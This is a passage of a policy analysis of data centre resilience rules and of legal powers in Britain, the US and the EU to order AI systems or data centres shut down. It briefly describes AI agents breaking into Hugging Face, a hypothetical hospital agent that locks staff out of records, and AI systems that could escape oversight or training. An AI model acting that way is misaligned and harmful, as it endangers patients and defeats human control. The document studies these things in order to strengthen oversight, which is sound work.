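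The regulator could designate a company only if it supplies a regulated organisation directly, which leaves a gap. Suppose a hospital buys booking software from a small company that relies on another company's login service. If the login company has no contract with the hospital or any other regulated organisation, the regulator could not designate it, even though its failure would stop the bookings.

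#### Is the Bill law yet?

The Bill was still not law on 5 December 2026. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and rejected one of them by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December. Even after it becomes law, the government will have to make further regulations before the data centre duties apply.

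The Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A Lords committee also called the Bill's scope "limited". It would exclude most of the public sector, although it would cover many data centres that serve the government. Ministers have also proposed an amendment on AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

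### NIS2 and Singapore's licences

The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers both data centres and cloud providers. It sets similar deadlines of 24 and 72 hours for reporting incidents, and requires a final report within a month. Whether NIS2 applies generally depends on a company's staff numbers and finances rather than the power its computers use, so a large company with a small data centre can come under NIS2 but remain below Britain's threshold.

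For the most important companies, EU countries must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Senior managers must approve their company's security measures and can be liable for failures. The directive takes effect through national laws, and in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 members that they had not fully adopted it.

Singapore passed a law in October 2026 that will require licences for about two-thirds of its 70 data centres. Fines can reach S$1 million or 10 per cent of a company's turnover in Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). Britain's 4 per cent fine could still be larger for a global cloud provider, because it applies to worldwide turnover.

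### How financial supervisors oversee clouds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and insurers to manage the risks from their technology suppliers, and lets European supervisors directly oversee the 19 suppliers they have named as critical. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise the four "critical third parties" on the Treasury's list.

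| | EU supervisors | British supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Records and premises, with limits on visits outside the EU | Records, with the option of an independent expert's review |
| Test | Important banks simulate attacks on live systems at least every three years, and relevant suppliers take part | Suppliers test severe failures and rehearse their response with some of their financial customers |
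| Order | Recommend changes to the supplier; as a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend or end a service | Order the supplier to act; as a last resort, restrict or forbid its services to financial firms |

EU supervisors can fine a supplier up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it withholds information or blocks an inspection. They can't use these fines to enforce their recommendations. A supplier can reject a recommendation, but it has to give reasons, and the supervisors can publish its refusal.

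The last-resort powers would be hard to use against a large cloud provider. If supervisors suddenly ordered banks to leave AWS, they could cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. A narrower demand, such as making European logins work without relying on data centres in Virginia, would be much more practical.

These regimes also affect companies that supervisors do not oversee directly. Gowling WLG notes that some data centre operators already have security and audit duties because their customers' contracts pass on DORA's requirements. A hospital that uses the same cloud region as a bank may benefit from any resulting improvements in security, but financial supervisors do not check whether the hospital could manage without that region.

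### The United States

American rules depend on the customer's industry. Bank regulators can examine companies that provide services to banks. Since 2022, those companies have had to warn affected banks as soon as possible about computer incidents likely to cause serious disruption for four hours or more. Hospitals must have plans for backing up data, recovering it and working in an emergency. Power companies follow NERC's security standards.

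A single cloud region can serve a bank, a hospital and a power company. Each regulator can examine the part that affects its sector, but none has general responsibility for how the region's failure would affect all three.

Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a paper from Vanderbilt University, argues for federal legislation that would treat large clouds more like utilities. It has six parts:

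- **Structural separation:** limiting cloud companies' ownership of businesses that compete with their customers.
- **Neutrality:** preventing providers from unfairly favouring some customers or their own products.
- **Portability and interoperability:** making it easier to move data and programs between clouds, or use several together.
- **Critical infrastructure status:** making the cloud a critical infrastructure sector of its own.
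- **Foreign ownership limits:** restricting foreign adversaries' ownership or control of American providers.
- **Customer checks:** requiring providers to know who their customers are.

Ramzanali argues for special rules partly because three companies hold about two-thirds of the cloud market. A better reason is that so many other sectors depend on the cloud. Concentration at this level is not unusual, since the three largest American broadband companies have 68 per cent of their market and the three largest airlines have 63 per cent.

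Portability would probably improve resilience the most, because it would make it cheaper to keep backups with another provider. Separation might make competition fairer, but it would not give a hospital a second copy of its records. Critical infrastructure status would also achieve little without further legislation, as has been the case in Britain since 2024.

### Could customers become less dependent?

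#### Exit plans

DORA requires banks to have tested exit plans for important services they buy from technology suppliers. In a useful test, the bank would copy the data to another system, start the service there and check that it works for real customers. A bank that relies on a written plan alone could easily miss a login system that runs only in the old cloud.

A plan for leaving a supplier over several months may not help in a sudden outage. Copying 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost five days, even at full speed, and a bank cannot copy anything from a cloud that has already failed.

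Ramzanali also notes that cloud providers charge customers to move data out. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban providers from charging customers for switching. This will make planned moves cheaper, but customers will still have to rewrite programs that depend on products only one provider offers, such as AWS's DynamoDB.

#### Spare capacity with a second provider

A copy already running with a second provider can take over much faster, but could nearly double the customer's computing costs. A cheaper option is to keep the data up to date there and reserve machines for emergencies.

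Unless capacity is reserved in advance, other cloud providers might not have enough machines to take over AWS's work. If market share is a rough guide to computing capacity, Microsoft and Google would together need about 74 per cent more (26 ÷ 35) to take over all of it. If only a tenth of the work were essential, they would need about 7 per cent more to take over that part. Governments could therefore pay to reserve capacity for hospitals and emergency services without trying to duplicate the whole cloud.

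#### Domestic clouds

Some British MPs see reliance on overseas technology companies as a risk to national security and the economy, and want the country to reduce it (Computer Weekly, *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT*, 2026). In June 2026 they proposed requiring the government to publish a "digital sovereignty" strategy that would include support for domestic technology. The Commons rejected the proposal by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In August the government suggested a narrower measure, a possible ban on essential services buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, 2026).

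A domestic provider would make it harder for a foreign government to cut off a hospital's computing, but it would not necessarily be more reliable. South Korea's government owned the data centre in Daejeon and still lost its officials' files. Keeping all data and computing in the country can also be dangerous in a war, as some AWS customers in Bahrain found.

A country could use a domestic provider for daily work and keep an encrypted copy abroad. This would protect against both foreign pressure and a local disaster, but it would cost more and require changes to some data laws.

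### Are several small providers safer than a large one?

A large cloud provider can afford security teams and spare sites that a small one cannot. Moving hospitals from one large provider to several small ones could therefore cause more failures in total, even if each failure affected fewer hospitals. The table gives an invented example with 100 hospitals.

| | One large provider | Ten small providers |
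|---|---|---|
| Hospitals per provider | 100 | 10 |
| Yearly downtime per provider | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Total hospital hours lost each year | 500 | 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of a serious break-in at each provider | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one break-in a year | 1% | 40% |

The small providers look worse on total downtime and break-ins. But if ten hospitals lose their records, the other 90 may be able to take their urgent patients, whereas if all 100 lose them together, patients have nowhere else to go. This advantage holds only if the small providers fail independently. If they all used the same security software, one faulty update could stop them all.

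Both small and large cloud providers have been vulnerable to attack. In August 2023 a ransomware attack on CloudNordic, a small Danish provider, destroyed most of its customers' data and the backups. That same summer Microsoft disclosed that Chinese hackers had used a stolen key to read American officials' email. A US government review later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

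For most hospitals, a large provider is probably the safer choice for everyday work, with a tested backup at a different company. Splitting the main service among small providers makes sense only if they can meet similar security standards.

### Which failures could these rules have shortened?

The table gives a rough judgement for six failures, assuming that similar rules had been in force and operators had followed them.

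| Failure | Most useful rule | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| NHS heatwave, 2022 | Inspection of cooling and backup systems | Might have prevented the failure |
| Synnovis, 2024 | Security duties for critical suppliers | Might have prevented or shortened it |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A duty to release updates gradually | Far fewer crashed machines |
| Daejeon, 2025 | Standby systems at another site | Much faster recovery, though not prevention |
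| Virginia, 2025 | Tests of how customers cope without the region | Shorter outages for prepared customers |
| Gulf, 2026 | Tested copies in another country | Shorter outages and less lost data |

The CrowdStrike result depends on a duty that the British Bill doesn't yet contain, because later regulations will set the requirements for critical suppliers. A general duty to take "appropriate" measures might not have changed how CrowdStrike released updates.

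Inspectors would probably not have found the rare timing fault in Virginia, but they could more easily have noticed that services in other regions depended on the Virginia region.

An inspector at Daejeon could have seen from a list of systems how few had standby servers. But the government was already late in opening its backup centre at Gongju. A regulator can threaten a private company with a fine for such a delay, but fining a government agency mostly moves public money from one budget to another.

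## Who may order a data centre or an AI system shut down?

A company that runs an AI system can normally stop it without anyone's permission. A government that wanted to stop the system against the company's wishes would mostly have to rely on laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 a British MP proposed amending a Bill to give the government a last-resort power to order an AI system or a data centre shut down in an emergency. Parliament did not adopt the proposal. The government has since added a clause on AI agents to the same Bill, but the clause does not appear to include a shutdown power.

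| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would decide | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment NC12, UK | Not adopted | A minister | An AI system or a whole data centre |
| National security directions, UK | In a Bill that is not yet law | A minister | A regulated organisation's use of an AI model |
| AI-agent clause, UK | In the same Bill | The government | Apparently nothing directly |
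| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer | Training, and every copy the developer controls |
| Right to Compute Act, Montana | In force | No official | Nothing; it requires a risk policy |
| Anthropic's draft bill, US | Leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Act, EU | In force, with some duties still to come | The European Commission or national authorities | The supply of a model or system in the EU |

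### Alex Sobel's amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the power as new clause 12 (NC12) of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one member of Plaid Cymru and one independent signed it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

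NC12 would have let ministers create the power later, through regulations. The text, Sobel (2026), *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, sets a three-part test for an emergency. The Secretary of State, the minister in charge, would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

1. there was a security or operational compromise of computer systems covered by the Bill;
2. an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused it or contributed to it, whether or not the AI was acting autonomously;
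3. the compromise posed a catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if it has a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services; significant damage to Britain's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities; or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Sobel told MPs that this definition followed the high-impact threshold in the national risk register, the government's assessment of the most serious threats to the country (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). NC12 does not mention the register or specify a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss. The minister would have to decide what "large-scale" and "reasonable likelihood" meant, unless the regulations defined them.

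#### What data centres would have to prepare

The regulations would have to place four duties on the operators of data centres that train or run AI:

- to have the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order;
- to provide a secure way for the minister to contact them;
- to hold regular emergency exercises;
- after a shutdown, to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

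An operator that failed in these duties would commit an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence, or might be about to, the minister could have the premises closed or the systems turned off.

Sobel expected the costs to be minimal, because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. This is plausible for equipment costs, since cloud providers can already stop individual machines. Exercises could cost much more if operators had to shut down and restart a working site.

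#### Parliament and the High Court

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, explain the reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The minister would also have to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that could escape human oversight.

If the minister uses the enforcement powers, such as closing the premises, NC12 guarantees the operator the right to immediately ask the High Court for relief. The court could confirm, change or cancel the minister's requirements, add new ones or order compensation. Sobel said that any operator served with an order would have this right, but NC12 guarantees it only when the minister uses those powers. An operator that simply obeyed the original order might have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a government decision, in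 which courts rarely award compensation.

NC12 provides only for written notice of action that the minister has already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a planned shutdown.

### Could the minister stop one AI system in a shared data centre?

Suppose a company develops an AI agent that schedules beds and operations, and sells it to 12 NHS trusts (the organisations that run England's public hospitals). The agent runs on rented machines in a data centre that also holds the trusts' patient records and a bank's payment system. One night the agent starts cancelling operations and locking staff out of the records. The developer blames a faulty update and, while it investigates, refuses to stop the agent.

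The first part of the test is easy to meet, because NHS trusts already have duties under the regulations that the Bill would amend. The second part is met because the trusts use the agent. Under NC12, an AI system is "used or deployed" if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services. The minister would also need some evidence that the agent was responsible, such as logs showing that the cancellations came from its account.

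The third part depends on the scale of the disruption. Leaving twelve trusts without patient records would probably count as large-scale disruption to an essential service, while cancelling a few appointments at one clinic would not.

NC12 lists data centres and AI systems as alternatives, so the minister could order only the AI system shut down, without disrupting the patient records or the bank's payments. But NC12 does not require the minister to choose the narrower order or to consider who else uses the building.

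The order would also have to reach the cloud provider or the developer, because the building's owner could stop the agent only by cutting off the bank as well. NC12 places its duties on whoever "operates a data centre", which might mean only the building's owner. In that case, participants in the emergency exercises could practise cutting the power, even though the hospitals would need someone to end a program. The regulations could avoid this by including cloud providers and AI developers in the exercises.

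If the minister closed the whole site, it could not reopen until the operator had completed the required reports and repairs. The hospital records would stay offline until then, even if nobody suspected the machines that held them. A better rule would let the operator restart unaffected services first.

Small changes to the facts could make a large difference:

| What happens | Would NC12 apply? | Reason |
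|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels a few appointments at one clinic | Probably not | The disruption is not large-scale |
| The agent locks 12 trusts out of their records | Probably | It meets all three parts of the test |
| A criminal's private agent attacks the trusts from rented machines | Unclear | Nobody may have made it available to the public or to essential services |
| A research model attacks the trusts during training | Probably not | The developer has not made it available to users |
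| The trusts' agent runs in another country | Unclear | The order would be hard to enforce |

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, said the shutdown power would help if someone was developing a superintelligent AI in Britain. As written, it might not apply until the developer had made the system available to users. That gap for research models is serious, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly using a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

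### What happened to the amendment?

Sobel did not ask MPs to vote on NC12 when they debated it on 16 June 2026. He hoped the government would add something similar to the Bill. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the Bill already let the Secretary of State give orders to regulated organisations when a compromise of their computer systems, or the threat of one, created a national security risk. He gave the example, recorded in Hansard, of an order to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

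This power might solve much of the problem in the invented case, because the minister could order the trusts to disconnect the agent from their records. That would protect patients even if the developer kept the agent running. The threshold might also be easier to meet, since a national security risk does not have to be catastrophic.

It is less clear whether the minister could make a cloud provider stop a customer's program, or give orders to an AI developer that the Bill did not otherwise regulate. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's definition of a digital service included AI models and agents.

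Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, told the Commons that Britain currently could not switch off dangerous AI systems. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Sobel cited as a precedent, might let the government close a data centre. The Act allows ministers to make temporary emergency regulations when existing laws are inadequate, and these can restrict the use of property and protect communications and health services. But ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and lawyers would have to draft the regulations during the emergency.

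Members of the House of Lords renewed the call for emergency powers in September. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that they wanted the government to be able to shut down dangerous systems, and that critics also wanted Britain to rely less on foreign technology.

On 12 October the government announced that it was drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. In his statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said officials would need to establish quickly what had gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. He also said the government was considering how the Bill could deal better with loss of control, for example through near-miss reporting.

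### The government's clause on AI agents

The government tabled its own amendment a week later, and on 26 October the Lords agreed to the new clause on loss of oversight or control of AI agents. Telecompaper reported that the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Many details will depend on later regulations, after consultation with industry.

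Smith (2026), who opposes the powers, gives the fullest description of them in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith wrote that the government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and make developers test their own models, and could impose sanctions on companies that refused. If a power company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad.

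None of these is a power to shut down an AI system or a data centre. Smith complained that the clause gave ministers too much control with too little scrutiny, so she would have had good reason to mention such a power. The later regulations could add duties, but it is unclear whether they could create a shutdown power.

In the invented hospital case, the clause might have let officials require tests before the trusts started using the agent, or inspect it afterwards. The minister would still need the developer's help or a national security direction to stop the agent that night.

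Smith also argues that regulation could make foreign developers slower to offer their best models in Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Further delays could harm British companies, which use foreign models to find weaknesses in their own software. But the delays the research found happened before the clause existed, so they do not show how many more it would cause.

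An earlier Commons amendment addressed the same need for information. It would have required the national cyber incident team to send technical details of AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the June debate. These details would help investigators learn from an emergency but would usually arrive too late to help stop one.

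### The United States

#### California's vetoed shutdown rule

SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to build a shutdown capability before training their largest models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model that the developer controlled, but not copies that others controlled.

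The bill also applied to companies that rented out large computing clusters. If a customer rented enough computing to train such a model, the company would have needed a way to shut down the machines the customer was using to train or run AI.

SB 1047 required developers to be able to stop their own models, and it let the state's attorney general sue and ask a court for an order. It did not give the governor a general power to order a shutdown. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, which NC12 did not.

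Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. This is a good objection to a rule meant to protect hospitals, because a small model with permission to change patient records could do more immediate harm than a large one that only answers questions. It is a weaker objection to a rule about losing control of the most capable models. SB 53, the AI safety law Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to build a shutdown capability.

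#### Montana's law on AI and infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 addresses the opposite concern, that the government will restrict computing too much. It requires state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The Act also covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. Whoever deploys the system must write a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. An early version would have required a way to return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time, but the final law appears to have replaced this with the policy requirement. A water company's policy could include an emergency switch, but the law does not authorise a state official to use it.

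If the two parts of the Act are read together, a Montana official who wanted to close a data centre would probably have to explain why stopping one AI system was not enough.

#### Federal proposals and existing powers

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Anthropic had circulated the confidential draft in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026.

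American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. But during a six-hour wait, AI agents working at the rate of the July attack, roughly 290 actions an hour, could take more than 1,700 actions. Under a court test, the government would also have to prove that the danger was imminent while it was still trying to find out what the system was doing.

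Another approach is to require developers to take part in federal testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced system without doing so. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it would not stop one that escaped during training.

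The US government has already cut off access to AI models by other means. British MPs said in June 2026 that the Trump administration had used export controls to withdraw foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Ward said the order also covered Mythos 5. The administration cited national security. Such an order can prevent a British hospital from using a model without shutting down the computers that run the model.

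Other existing powers fit an AI emergency less well. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. A court might not accept that an AI data centre is such a facility, or that a rogue AI creates a threat of war. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues also doubted whether officials could lawfully cut the power quickly.

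### What can the European Union order?

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over AI models than the British clause appears to. If a general-purpose model raises serious concerns about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require its developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission gained these powers in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying.

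National authorities can order companies to correct, withdraw or recall other AI systems that present a risk. A company has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority can set a shorter deadline.

The Act also requires AI systems used for safety in electricity, water, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them. This must be possible with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this requirement until as late as December 2027.

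These rules suit a company that sells a dangerous product and has an office that officials can contact. They are less useful against a criminal running a stolen model, who has no product to withdraw. They also do not give the Commission a general power to cut the electricity to a data centre. In an emergency, the authority to do that would probably come from national law.

### Could a government misuse a shutdown power?

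A minister could use a shutdown power to silence critics or put pressure on a company. Governments already shut down communications for political reasons, and a data centre might host the website of a newspaper or an opposition party as well as an AI system.

NC12 provides some protection, because the minister would need reasonable grounds for the decision and would have to explain it to Parliament within a week. But the government might say the evidence was secret, especially if the claimed danger was to intelligence work. NC12 also sets no end date for a shutdown. Parliament would debate the order but would not have to approve it.

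Under the Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse seven days after the government presents them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. A shutdown power could follow the same model, and a judge could also review the evidence in private within a day or two. A minister could still act quickly, but would find it harder to keep a site closed without good reason.

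### Who pays for a false alarm?

Some shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. NC12's phrase "reasonable likelihood" doesn't specify how certain officials must be before they act, so two ministers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the law.

Compensation would make false alarms easier to accept. NC12 lets the High Court order compensation after the minister has used the enforcement powers, but does not guarantee it. A fixed scheme might be better, since a company that expected prompt payment would have less reason to resist an order.

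A legal order can also help a company that wants to cooperate. If a cloud provider stopped the hospital agent on its own initiative and the alarm proved false, the developer might sue for breach of contract. An official order would give the provider a defence. Without one, the provider might wait for more evidence while the agent kept cancelling operations.

### Who protects the other customers?

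Sobel argued that the cost of inaction would far exceed the cost of compliance. He gave the example of the 2024 attack on the laboratory company Synnovis, which had direct costs of at least £32.7 million. But a shutdown power could also do harm beyond the cost of compliance if it were used by mistake. The Synnovis attack suggests how much, because patients would also lose their appointments if a minister took the systems offline.

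NC12 offers little help to these patients or their hospitals. It requires the minister to tell the "operator or provider" about the right to go to court, but not to tell the other customers in the building, who might not know about the order until their systems stop.

A better law would require the minister to stop only the AI system where possible, and to check which essential services share its machines before closing anything larger. The check would need to be quick. It might take a few minutes if the operator already had a list of hospitals and emergency services that depended on the site. Without such a list, the minister would have to choose between delaying the shutdown and accepting harm that nobody had estimated.

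### What if the system runs abroad?

A British shutdown order is most useful for computers in Britain, but the five largest AI sites are all in the United States. Miotti argues that a country is "not truly sovereign on AI" if it cannot switch off a threat on its own soil. This is a reasonable argument for a domestic power, but that power would be limited, because a model could keep running in Ohio even if Britain closed all its own AI data centres.

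Sobel sees this as a reason to host more data centres in Britain, where the government can regulate them. But strict shutdown rules might lead companies to move their AI work to countries without such rules. A rule that applied only in rare emergencies would probably have little effect, since companies also choose sites for their electricity, land and network connections.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted these principles to come before a separate British AI bill.

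As announced, the Manchester Compact does not appear to include a procedure for one country to request a shutdown in another. Sharing incident reports would help, because foreign officials would need evidence before they acted. Countries would also have to agree on whom to contact, how quickly to respond and whether harm in one country could justify a shutdown in another.

If the invented hospital agent ran in the United States, a British minister could use the Bill's national security power to make the 12 trusts disconnect it. To stop the agent itself, the minister would need help from its developer or the US government. Under Anthropic's draft, American officials would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether the disruption of 12 British hospital trusts would meet that standard.
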